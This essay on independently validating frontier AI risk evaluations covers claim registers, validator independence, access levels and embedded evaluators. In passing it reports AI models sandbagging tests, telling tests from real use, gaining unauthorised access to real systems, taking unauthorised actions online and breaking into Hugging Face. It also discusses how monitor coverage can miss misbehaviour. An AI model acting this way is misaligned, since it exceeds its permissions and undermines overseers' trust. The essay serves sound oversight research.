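# Independent Validation of Frontier AI Risk Evaluations After Deployment

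## What a frontier risk evaluation claims and what validating it means

A frontier model is among the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Before releasing one, a developer usually runs pre-deployment evaluations, which test what the model can do, what it tends to do, and what its safeguards prevent. Safeguards are measures such as refusals, filters and restricted access that limit harm. The developer then publishes the results with a conclusion about how dangerous the model is. In independent validation, someone other than the developer checks whether the tests support that conclusion, both at release and later, once there is evidence from real use.

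The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, observes that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on these tests (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). It also finds that there is no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

### From a test result to a decision

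An evaluation records what a model did on specific tasks under specific conditions. The developer uses this result to make a risk claim, which is a statement about behaviour or harm outside the test. The claim then supports a decision to release, restrict or withhold the model.

A case from 2025 shows the difference between a test score, the claim it is used to support, and the decision that follows. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies tested new models for their ability to help with biological weapons, could not rule out that the models would give a novice meaningful help, and released them with additional safeguards. A critic could accept every score in those tests but reject the claim, arguing that answering questions about a laboratory procedure is very different from carrying one out. Another critic could accept the claim but reject the decision, arguing that the added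 safeguards were too weak. Validation is relevant to the first dispute and to the factual part of the second, but tests cannot determine how much risk is worth taking.

A risk model connects an evaluation's result to its claim by describing the steps through which a capability leads to harm. According to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, evaluators cannot turn test results into risk assessments without one. A score on coding tasks, for example, means little until someone explains how that skill would help an attacker target a power grid. The risk model also affects how the test should be designed. If the concern is an attack by a beginner, the prompts should resemble a beginner's, and the Institute suggests taking them from recorded conversations with beginners.

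AI developers use "evaluation" to mean the test itself, which can mislead readers from other industries. In general risk-management standards, "risk evaluation" means judging an estimated risk against criteria set beforehand, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains.

### Capabilities, propensities and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, testers give the model software tools and ask it to find a piece of text hidden on a target computer. A propensity evaluation measures what the model tends to do when it has a choice. Testers might give it a programming task that has no honest solution and count how often it claims success anyway. A safeguard evaluation measures whether protections work, for example by having specialists try to get the model to answer a request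 it should refuse.

These tests support different kinds of claim. A capability test shows the least a model can do, because better prompts, better tools or further training might bring out more. Evaluators call bringing out a model's abilities elicitation, and the AI Security Institute concedes that its own elicitation is far from the ceiling a well-motivated actor could reach. A propensity test measures how often a model behaves in a certain way, but only in the situations the testers thought to create. A safeguard result applies only to the attacks that testers tried. The tests also depend on one another. A model that refuses to answer can look incapable, so capability testers may have to break the safeguards first. Once a developer concedes that a model is dangerously capable, the developer's whole case for release may rest on the safeguard tests.

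Testers cannot measure the gravest risks directly, because nobody can responsibly ask a model to help cause mass casualties and see whether it works. They use safer proxy tasks instead. The Institute's most direct substitute is the human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with AI help and with existing tools such as internet search. These studies are slow and costly, so evaluators rely on automated question sets, hoping that the scores track what uplift studies and expert probing would find. The Institute says it is an open scientific question how far automated tests can replace these methods, and it warns against basing strong claims on automated testing alone.

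Developers publish all this in two main forms, system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a model and describes its intended uses, limitations and test results. Ziosi and colleagues find that adoption of such documents is uneven and that most organisations do not systematically list how people might misuse their systems. In a risk report, the developer goes further and uses evaluations and other evidence to argue for a conclusion about how large a risk is. The report resembles the safety case used in older industries, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The difference matters to validators because a risk report has to state the inference from evidence to risk, which an outsider can then challenge, while a system card can list scores and leave that inference to the reader.

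### What validation is

Validation means checking whether an evaluation supports the claim drawn from it, both when the claim is made and afterwards. The validator is the party, other than the developer, that does this checking. Three related activities are easy to confuse with validation.

Repeating a test can expose a scoring error or a lucky run, but it cannot show that the test was the right one, since a bad test may give the same wrong answer every time. A compliance audit checks whether an organisation followed its standards, policies and procedures. A developer could pass one by running every test it promised in its policy, even if the tests predicted nothing. Approving a release means weighing risks against benefits and taking responsibility for the choice, which a validator informs but does not make. The AI Security Institute wrote, before February 2025, that the science was too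 young for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe. A year later, Bengio and colleagues found that computer scientists still could not give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system would avoid specific harmful behaviours.

Measurement theory has names for several ways a test can fail to support a claim. The figures in the examples below are invented.

**Reliability** is the degree to which a repeated measurement gives the same result. Suppose a model solves 30 of 50 hacking tasks, or 60%. If the tasks are a random sample of their kind, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), about 7 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 46% to 74%. A developer whose danger threshold is 70% cannot tell from this test whether the model is above or below it. Red-teaming, in which people play the attacker and probe for weaknesses, is less reliable still. According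 to Bengio and colleagues, its results vary with the team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available. A single attempt cannot measure this variation, yet the AI Security Institute says that testers usually try each scenario only once.

**Construct validity** is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A model might score 90% on a multiple-choice virology exam by ruling out implausible options. The score would be repeatable, but it would be little evidence of whether the model could help someone whose experiment had gone wrong.

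**Predictive validity** is how well a result forecasts what happens outside the test. If a developer ranks three models by how readily they give dangerous medical advice, but finds the opposite order in production traffic (the real conversations and tasks that released models handle), the ranking had poor predictive validity. Even a test with good construct validity, such as one that measures hacking skill accurately, may forecast harm badly, because harm also depends on who obtains the model and how well the targets defend themselves.

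**Calibration** is agreement between predicted and actual rates. Suppose a developer predicts that a harmful behaviour will occur in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, or 500 times in 5 million. If graders, the people or models who label outputs, find 2,500 cases, the true rate is 1 in 2,000, five times the forecast. The same fivefold error on every model would leave their ranking unchanged, so a test can rank models correctly while misstating how bad each one is. Developers usually need to know how bad a model is to decide whether to release it. A claim that serious harm is "unlikely" can't be checked for calibration because it doesn't give a rate.

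### The precedent in banking

The idea that validation should continue after a tool goes into use comes largely from banks, which rely on quantitative models to grant loans, value assets and set capital. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, describes validation as work to verify that models perform as expected, in line with their design objectives and business uses. A "model" in this sense is a method that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower defaults. Its counterpart in AI is the risk evaluation, which turns test results into an estimate of danger, while the AI model is closer to the borrower, which is what is being assessed.

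The supervisors wanted validation to have three core elements. A review of conceptual soundness examines the model's design, its assumptions and the evidence for them. Ongoing monitoring checks whether changes in products, clients or markets have made the model unfit for its use. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened, for instance by back-testing, which compares forecasts with outcomes from a period the builders did not use in development. Banks were to review each model at least once a year. The Federal Reserve also warned that in good times, estimates of risk can become too optimistic and the available data may not reflect stressed conditions. Evaluators may be similarly tempted to underestimate the risks of a frontier model after six months of use without incident.

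Validators were to have no part in building or using the model and no stake in the verdict. Developers could do some of the work, provided that an independent party reviewed it critically and added its own checks. The longer text issued with the letter, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), calls the aim "effective challenge" and says that it takes incentives, competence and influence. (The OCC, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.) Influence is the easiest of these to forget, but a challenge is not effective if the critic finds a flaw and cannot get anyone to act on it.

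On 17 April 2026 the supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, retains the three elements and effective challenge. It drops the yearly minimum and lets the timing of validation vary with the model and its purpose. It sets no enforceable standards, so a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. It also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are novel and rapidly evolving. The OCC announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of such systems in its notice of the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

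The OCC followed on 4 November 2026 with a framework for examiners who assess generative and agentic AI in banks. It creates no new requirements, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. The law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) describes a passage directly relevant to frontier models, in which the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary from run to run or its behaviour changes with updates, prompts or third-party modifications.

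Banking offers a method for validating models, but its rules do not bind AI developers. The analogy is also imperfect. A bank's validators can be its own employees, who are independent of the model's builders but not of the bank. A lender also learns within a known period whether a loan went bad, and bears the loss itself, whereas an AI developer generally has no known period for learning whether the harms it evaluated have occurred and does not bear the losses itself.

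### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between models' performance in pre-deployment tests and their behaviour in the real world. Part of the gap is a failure of construct validity, as many benchmarks do not accurately measure the capability they are meant to measure, and shortcuts on multiple-choice questions inflate scores. Scores can also be too low. In experiments, some models have underperformed during evaluations, a pattern known as sandbagging. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than before, which may change how they behave. Because the errors can go in either direction, a developer cannot correct a score by adding a fixed safety margin.

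Predictive validity is also weak. In one study the report describes, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable counterparts. Another study, in a medical setting, covered more than 300,000 real interactions and found clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses from models with strong benchmark results. These studies show that a good score can't be assumed to predict how a model behaves in use. But both concern everyday errors, which are frequent enough to observe, so they do not show that tests for weapons-related capabilities fail to the same extent.

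Evaluations miss some failures because no tester thought of them. Researchers got past safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. The possible uses are too varied for any set of tests written before release to cover.

### Why the developer's own check is not enough

The developer is in some respects the best-placed evaluator. It knows what data went into training, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests, and much of this never reaches the public. It may also have internal systems more capable than anything it sells. After release, it can study use of its own service at a scale outsiders cannot match. Almost no one else could repeat the work from scratch, since a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

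The same company has incentives to find the risks acceptable. Delaying a release for more testing could lose customers to a less cautious rival, and many of the possible harms would fall on third parties, as Bengio and colleagues point out. These incentives can matter even when everyone is honest. The people who design a test are also poorly placed to notice a risk they left out, because they share the test's assumptions. An outside evaluator can choose different risks to examine, which the AI Security Institute counts among the main benefits of independence. Independence is worth little without information, however, because an outsider who sees only the published scores can question the company's argument but cannot check the evidence for it.

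The first difficulty in validating a frontier evaluation is access, because the developer holds most of what the validator needs. Another is that the model, its users and its surroundings keep changing after the test, so a claim that was sound at release can become false without anyone having made a mistake. The hardest is that the outcomes that matter most are too rare to count. A bank can check its predicted defaults against a year of actual ones, but nobody can wait for a mass-casualty attack to check a forecast of its risk.

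## Turning an evaluation's conclusion into claims that can be checked

A validator cannot check a conclusion such as "the risk is low", because hardly any evidence could contradict it. To avoid this problem, the developer can write a register of claims before release, which is a dated list of the statements the release decision rests on. Each statement is worded so that later evidence can support it or count against it.

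### What "very low" and "low" meant in practice

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes periodic Risk Reports. On the web page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, it says these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This is the risk that a model with wide access inside an organisation deliberately tampers with the organisation's work in ways that lead to catastrophe.

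Anthropic did define the quantity it was rating. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi goes through the argument, in which each part of the risk is a product:

risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm nobody prevents

The terms were then described with adjectives instead of numbers. For example, severe misalignment that is pervasive but undetected is "very unlikely", and the harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these phrases to mean a 1% chance of misalignment and a 60% chance of stopping the harm, so the chance of unmitigated harm would be 0.4%. Another might read them as 5% and 50%, which would make it 2.5%, about six times as high. These numbers are illustrative, but the wording allows both readings. thezvi doubts that any strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium".

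Anthropic's earlier ratings show that a label can stay the same when the assessed risk rises. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's deployed models "very low, but not fully negligible". The *Alignment Risk Update* (Anthropic, 2026), published in April, rated the risk from a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the rating in the summary of the system card for its next model, Mythos 5, from "low" to "very low" because another section gave the lower rating. The summary included no figure that would have let readers catch the error.

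The danger being rated also changed. In its February report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of harm. According to thezvi, the August threat model leaves them out. It's therefore hard to treat the two ratings as measurements of the same danger at different times.

Anthropic attributed the August change to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the disclosures. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. On 4 August, the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live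 internet. Anthropic also wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, but that it was raising the rating because it had become less certain.

This decision was cautious, and Anthropic was candid about it. But readers can't tell from a one-word rating whether Anthropic's estimate of the risk rose or only became less certain. If Anthropic had given an interval, such as 0.01% to 0.1%, greater uncertainty would have raised the upper end and left the central estimate roughly where it was, while evidence of greater danger would have moved the whole interval up.

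Hardly any observation could have shown the earlier rating to be wrong. Months without a catastrophe would be expected under either "very low" or "low" risk, and even a catastrophe would be compatible with both, since very unlikely things sometimes happen. The premises behind the ratings were easier to refute. Redwood Research, a safety research group, quotes the April conclusion that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". Discovering one such propensity would refute that conclusion. In a later analysis of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", which weakens any argument that relies on such audits. But the "very low" rating did not specify in advance how many such failures would be too many, so Anthropic could accept the evidence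 and still maintain that the rating probably held.

Other parts of the August report are much easier to check. Anthropic tested whether its models could find the root cause of technical problems that its staff had already solved, and it treated 85% as the score of a model that could replace its research staff. Its best internal model scored 62.8%, thezvi reports. An outsider with access could rerun the test and could also dispute the 85% threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the security blog ai.rud.is, makes the same contrast, calling the risk labels the least interesting part of the report and praising the specific, falsifiable statements in the report's accounts of incidents.

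### Writing an entry

The developer starts from its release decision. It writes an entry for each statement that decision depended on, meaning the developer would have restricted or withheld the model if it had believed the statement false.

The entry first describes the event precisely enough that two graders working independently would label the same conversation the same way. This precision is hard to achieve. For example, Anthropic once set a threshold at AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic rewrote the threshold to specify capabilities.

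The claim should also specify its population and denominator. Suppose a model can misreport its use of a tool only when it has tools, and it has them in one conversation in ten. A rate of 5 per 100,000 across all conversations is then 50 per 100,000 across conversations with tools. A developer that does not specify the denominator can later choose whichever one makes the result look better.

The period needs a start and an end. The August report covered events up to 15 July, but the Institute's runs took place between 25 and 28 July, according to ai.rud.is. It makes sense to revise a warning when news arrives after the cut-off, but a forecast's period must stay fixed, or its author can always wait for better data.

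The entry should give the coverage and error rate of the instrument, which is whatever counts the cases. One of Anthropic's monitors reads a random 0.2% of certain internal traffic, according to ai.rud.is. If a model misbehaved 100 times in that traffic, the chance that the sample contained no cases would be 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. Finding no cases in the sample would therefore be very weak evidence that there were none in the traffic.

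The developer then gives the predicted value with an interval, and states the model version, tools, safeguards and users for which the prediction holds. Finally, the developer must specify, before any data arrive, what result would count against the claim, because a threshold is easy to reinterpret once a model has crossed it. thezvi expects that if a leading developer's model crossed a risk threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He accepts that rules must sometimes loosen, but wants a much higher bar for changing them while a case is pending. In a register, the developer can add a dated correction but can't delete the original entry.

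### An invented example: claim A

Model X and all figures about it are invented. Claim A is that a given deception about tool use occurs in at most 5 of 100,000 conversations. The full entry might look like this.

| Field | Claim A (invented) |
|---|---|
| Event | Model X tells a user that it ran a tool, such as a web search or a program, when the log shows no such call. Role-play requested by the user does not count. |
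| Population and denominator | Conversations in the public chat service in which Model X had at least one tool; rate per 100,000 |
| Period | The first 90 days after release |
| Instrument | An automated grader compares the model's statements with the tool log in a random sample of 1,000,000 conversations. Two people check every flag. On labelled examples, the grader finds 80% of true cases. |
| Predicted value | 2.5 per 100,000, with a 90% interval from 1 to 5 |
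| Conditions | The released version, with its original instructions, tools and safeguards |
| Result that counts against it | 52 or more confirmed cases in the sample |

The prediction comes from a pre-release test in which graders confirmed 8 cases in 400,000 simulated conversations. Since the grader finds 80% of true cases, this suggests about 10 real ones, or 2.5 per 100,000 conversations. Chance variation alone gives a 90% interval of roughly 1.2 to 4.5 per 100,000. The developer widens this to 1 to 5 because simulated users may not behave like real ones.

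The figure of 52 follows from the upper limit. At exactly 5 cases per 100,000 conversations, a million conversations would contain about 50 cases, of which the grader would find about 40. If cases occur independently, the grader would find 52 or more only about 4% of the time. A count of 29 or fewer would be equally unlikely, so the developer can register it as support for the claim. A count from 30 to 51 would be inconclusive. Without the correction for missed cases, 45 confirmed cases would appear to be within the limit, although they imply a true rate of about 5.6 per 100,000.

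The developer should also register that the claim will be marked untested if the validator never receives the sample. Otherwise, the developer could protect a bad prediction by withholding data.

### Choosing the form of the prediction

Claim A is a rate, because the release decision depends on how often users are deceived. A ranking, such as "Model X will do this less often than its predecessor", can be checked with a less accurate grader. A grader that misses half of all cases will still put two models in the right order on average, provided it misses the same share for both. But a ranking can be correct while both models are unacceptable, so it is more useful for deciding which version to release than for deciding whether to release one at all.

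An upper bound suits a decision that depends on whether a rate stays below a limit, but a developer can make any bound safe by setting it high enough. "At most 500 per 100,000" would almost certainly hold, and nobody would learn anything from confirming it. The central estimate in claim A guards against this because it can be too high or too low. If the true rate were 0.1 per 100,000, the bound would hold, but the developer would still have to explain why its test overstated the rate 25-fold.

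Publishing predictions is the better default because anyone can then hold the developer to them. But some entries would help an attacker or leak into a future model's training data. Anthropic left certain weaknesses in its monitoring out of its public report partly to keep them out of training data, as ai.rud.is describes. The developer can seal such a prediction by giving the text to the validator and publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that no longer matches the file if anyone edits it. The developer should also publish the number of sealed entries and the date for opening them. Otherwise it could seal several contradictory predictions and open only the one that came true.

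Claims also need to expire. A fixed date is hard to dispute, but a claim with 60 days left may already be obsolete if the developer changed the model yesterday. Expiry on change solves that problem, but someone has to notice the change and agree that it matters, and release logs don't show shifts in how people use a model. Claim A should therefore lapse after 90 days or at the first change to its listed conditions, whichever comes first. The developer can't cite a lapsed claim without new evidence, even though the claim wasn't necessarily false. The developer can also agree in advance on triggers, which are events or measurements that require a new test.

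### What claims B and C lack

Claim B is that Model X cannot complete a stated multi-step cyber exercise within a stated budget. Suppose the exercise is a simulated 12-step attack on a company network, with $1,000 of computing for each attempt. One documented success would seem to refute the claim, but "cannot" also needs a number of attempts. If testers tried 20 times and failed every time, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, and an attacker with a 14% success rate has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The claim also omits the elicitation, meaning which tools and prompts the testers used, whether they trained the model further, and whether its safeguards were on. It has no end date either, although falling prices would let the same $1,000 buy more computing next year. The developer can supply all of these details, but the claim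 would still cover only one exercise, and extending it to attacks on real networks would require a separate claim.

Claim C is that Model X does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. Developers base their most serious decisions on claims like this, yet nearly every field is blank. "Materially" has no stated size. "Novice" could mean a school-leaver or a chemistry graduate. "Help" needs a comparison, perhaps with internet search. Nobody can ethically run the experiment, so there is no population of attempts to count and no instrument. A developer could instead use a proxy task and claim that Model X raises novices' success at a harmless laboratory procedure by less than 10 percentage points over internet search. That claim can be checked, but it is a different claim, and the developer has to argue separately that the procedure is a good proxy for making the weapon.

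### The objection that numbers give false precision

Many people who assess these risks would resist putting figures on them. A number looks like a measurement, and readers who remember "2.5 per 100,000" will forget the interval and the assumptions. Anthropic's experience lends the objection some weight, because an early version of its policy included a precise number that the company had no means of measuring. This was a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin between the point at which a test raises the alarm and the dangerous capability itself. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer. It had relied on observation and rough prediction because its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence. Developers who keep registers could also be tempted to make claims about whatever is easy to count and cover the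 worst dangers only in a paragraph of prose.

Validators can score a developer's risk estimates if they are given as numerical intervals rather than adjectives. If a developer gives many 90% intervals, about nine in ten should contain the outcome, and a validator can count how many do. A developer that knows little can still give a wide interval, such as 0.1 to 50, which shows the uncertainty that a word like "low" would hide.

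This reply seems decisive for claim A, and it holds for claim B once the developer has specified the attempts. It fails for claim C as worded, because an interval for the chance of a biological attack cannot be scored if no attack occurs, and a single attack would barely test it. A figure there would be falsely precise. The developer should put numbers on the parts of claim C that someone can observe and write "no instrument" in the field for the rest, which gives the reader more information than "very low".

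## Choosing the validator and settling access, payment and publication

Someone other than the developer needs to check a register of claims, and the terms of that work can determine the result before the work begins. Claim A, for example, is about how often Model X deceives users about its tools. If the developer picked the conversations, a validator could grade a million of them perfectly and still get the wrong rate. The two sides therefore need to settle who checks the claims, who pays, what the validator may see and what it may publish, preferably before either knows what the data will show.

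### Government institute, non-profit or commercial firm

A government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, does not depend on developers for its income. It can also consult security agencies about weapons, which few private groups can do. But the ministers who oversee it may be seeking investment from the same companies, and unless a law gives it powers, it needs the developer's permission to see anything unreleased. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence. It proposes a mix of for-profit and non-profit auditors, partly so that the public need not rely entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and speed.

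Non-profits already do much of the outside evaluation. METR tests what AI systems can do on their own, and Transluce studies how models behave. These groups rely on donors instead of clients. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But donors can have their own interests. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of such groups, have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations and staff who move between the groups and the industry.

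A commercial firm can grow with demand, but it wants the developer to hire it again. This matters less when the firm has many clients and could afford to lose one. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a specialist firm could lose much of its business if one left.

The best choice depends on the claim. Any of the three could handle claim A, which requires sound statistics and access to conversations. Claim B, about the cyber exercise, suits a firm that specialises in penetration testing. A government institute is better placed for claim C, about biological weapons, because the details of the threat may be secret. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and practitioners, asks developers to use several organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

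The parties should also agree on what kind of checking they want. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes confirmation, in which outsiders examine how the developer did its assessment and whether the conclusions follow, from robustness assessments, which apply independent methods. Confirmation would catch a grading error in claim A, while a robustness assessment might find a kind of deception that the developer never thought to grade. In the Forum's account, developers may choose when to involve outsiders and how deeply. That discretion is a weakness after release, because a developer could decline to bring outsiders back once the figures start to look bad.

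### Who pays, and who chooses

In many industries, the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured how much this distorted audits in the Indian state of Gujarat and tested a remedy. The state required certain polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit.

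The researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They left about half the plants under the old system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also sent technical staff to repeat a random share of the measurements, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, they also tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

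Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants then cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the heaviest polluters made the largest cuts.

The experiment is good evidence that auditors' incentives can affect both their reports and the behaviour of the companies they audit. It does not show how much each reform contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Several conditions in Gujarat are missing in AI. The back-checkers could measure the same chimney again, and the regulator could punish a plant that exceeded the limit. A frontier developer often faces no penalty for a bad report beyond embarrassment. Random assignment also helps less when only a few validators are qualified and they all know the developers well.

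Back-checking carries over best, at least for claims like A. Suppose a validator reviews 60 conversations that an automated grader has flagged, and wrongly dismisses 15. A second validator who re-examines a random 12 of the 60 has about a 98% chance of finding at least one mistake. The figures are invented, but they show that a small second check can be a real deterrent. Nobody can back-check claim C this way, because there is no true reading to compare with the report.

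Central payment would solve only part of the problem in AI, where some leading evaluators already refuse fees. METR does not accept compensation for its evaluations, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which developers meter use of their models. Transluce is taking no payment for a six-week assessment inside OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. These evaluators still depend on the developer to invite them back. Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's rules on independence cannot stop a company from using future access to pressure evaluators.

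A central pool would therefore work better if the body that ran it also chose the validator and secured access for a fixed term. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the company. The letter's signatories would rule out payment that depends on the findings, and want funding to continue even when they are unflattering.

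### What the validator may see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into model access, information about the model, and time, and combines these into three access levels.

At AL1, evaluators have black-box access, which means they can send the model prompts and read its outputs, and they receive minimal information. At AL2, they have grey-box access to some of the model's internal workings, such as log-probabilities, the numerical scores a model gives to possible next words. These scores allow more precise measurement than sampled answers alone. AL2 evaluators also receive substantial information about how the developer built and tested the model. At AL3, evaluators have white-box access, which means they can examine all the internal workings and train the model further, and they receive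 comprehensive information.

More access reduces the chance of missing a dangerous capability. It can also prevent false alarms by giving evaluators the context to tell a real ability from a faulty test. More time helps for the same reasons. The AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A week leaves little time to fix a faulty test and rerun it.

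Developers have legitimate reasons to be cautious about access. Someone with a model's log-probabilities can work out details of its design, and someone who can retrain the model can remove its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks, for example by letting evaluators run analyses through a controlled interface without giving them the model itself.

The scale is for tests of dangerous capabilities, so validating claim A after release also requires a random sample of conversations, the matching tool logs, and proof of how the developer drew the sample. The validator needs the old model too. Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access to a model even after updates replace it, so that others can replicate results. Without the old version, a validator who sees the rate of deception double cannot easily tell whether the model or its users changed.

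### How much a reader can conclude

Readers can't judge how far to trust a result from the evaluator's access alone. An evaluator with AL3 access might know a lot about a model but nothing about whether the company runs its safeguards as described. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit supports.

| Level | Basis of the audit | What a reader can conclude |
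|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited look at particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The findings hold for the systems examined, if the company's information was accurate |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the company | The findings cover the company more broadly and depend less on its word |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, with deeper checks of systems and processes | Ordinary errors and omissions are unlikely to have escaped, but a determined deception might have |
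| AAL-4 | Continuous checking designed to withstand deception | The company did not deceive the auditor in any way that matters to the findings |

A report on Claim A could be labelled "independently validated" at AAL-1, AAL-2 or AAL-4, but the validator could check different things at each level. At AAL-1, it might regrade the conversations the developer supplied. At AAL-2, it could also read the sampling code and question the engineers who ran it. At AAL-4, it would have evidence that nobody had removed conversations before the sample was drawn.

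Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level achieved in practice when they wrote, and recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so no current audit can rule out serious deception by a developer. They also want every finding to list its assumptions and expire when they no longer hold.

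### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to internal systems and staff, but is employed by someone else. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model comes too late for dangers that arise while the developer is using it internally, and reveals little about the company's own monitoring and controls. Apollo cites the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Apollo believes tests of a final version could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

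In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". That month, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommended continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and a clear route for escalating concerns.

Anthropic's work with METR shows how an outside group can check an argument the developer has already written. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, according to METR. METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The first, published on 20 October, covers the misalignment section, which contains the raised misalignment rating, so readers can compare METR's verdict with Anthropic's text. The second,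 published on 5 November, covers the section on automated research.

OpenAI announced a different arrangement on 16 November, with four organisations each investigating one subject.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer in training, tests or internal use | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results on internal-only models |
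| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Transluce's task is the closest to validation, because it involves judging how well OpenAI's alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends, capture behaviour such as deception. Apollo's task also fits the register well. thezvi quotes the four claims Apollo will examine, including that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use", which a single documented attempt would refute.

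The time and staff available to validators vary widely. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, or roughly 100 person-weeks. Transluce has six weeks from early December, and both sides intend a fuller assessment in early 2027. In earlier, much smaller visits, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack, at most 18 person-days between them, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which one of the researchers said were often wrong or overconfident. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI, but these admissions come from the researchers themselves.

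Small teams can still find faults. METR reported new vulnerabilities from its three weeks at Anthropic and from a similar exercise at OpenAI conducted by one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee. But concluding that no serious flaw exists requires much broader testing than finding one, and a team of one or two cannot do that in three weeks.

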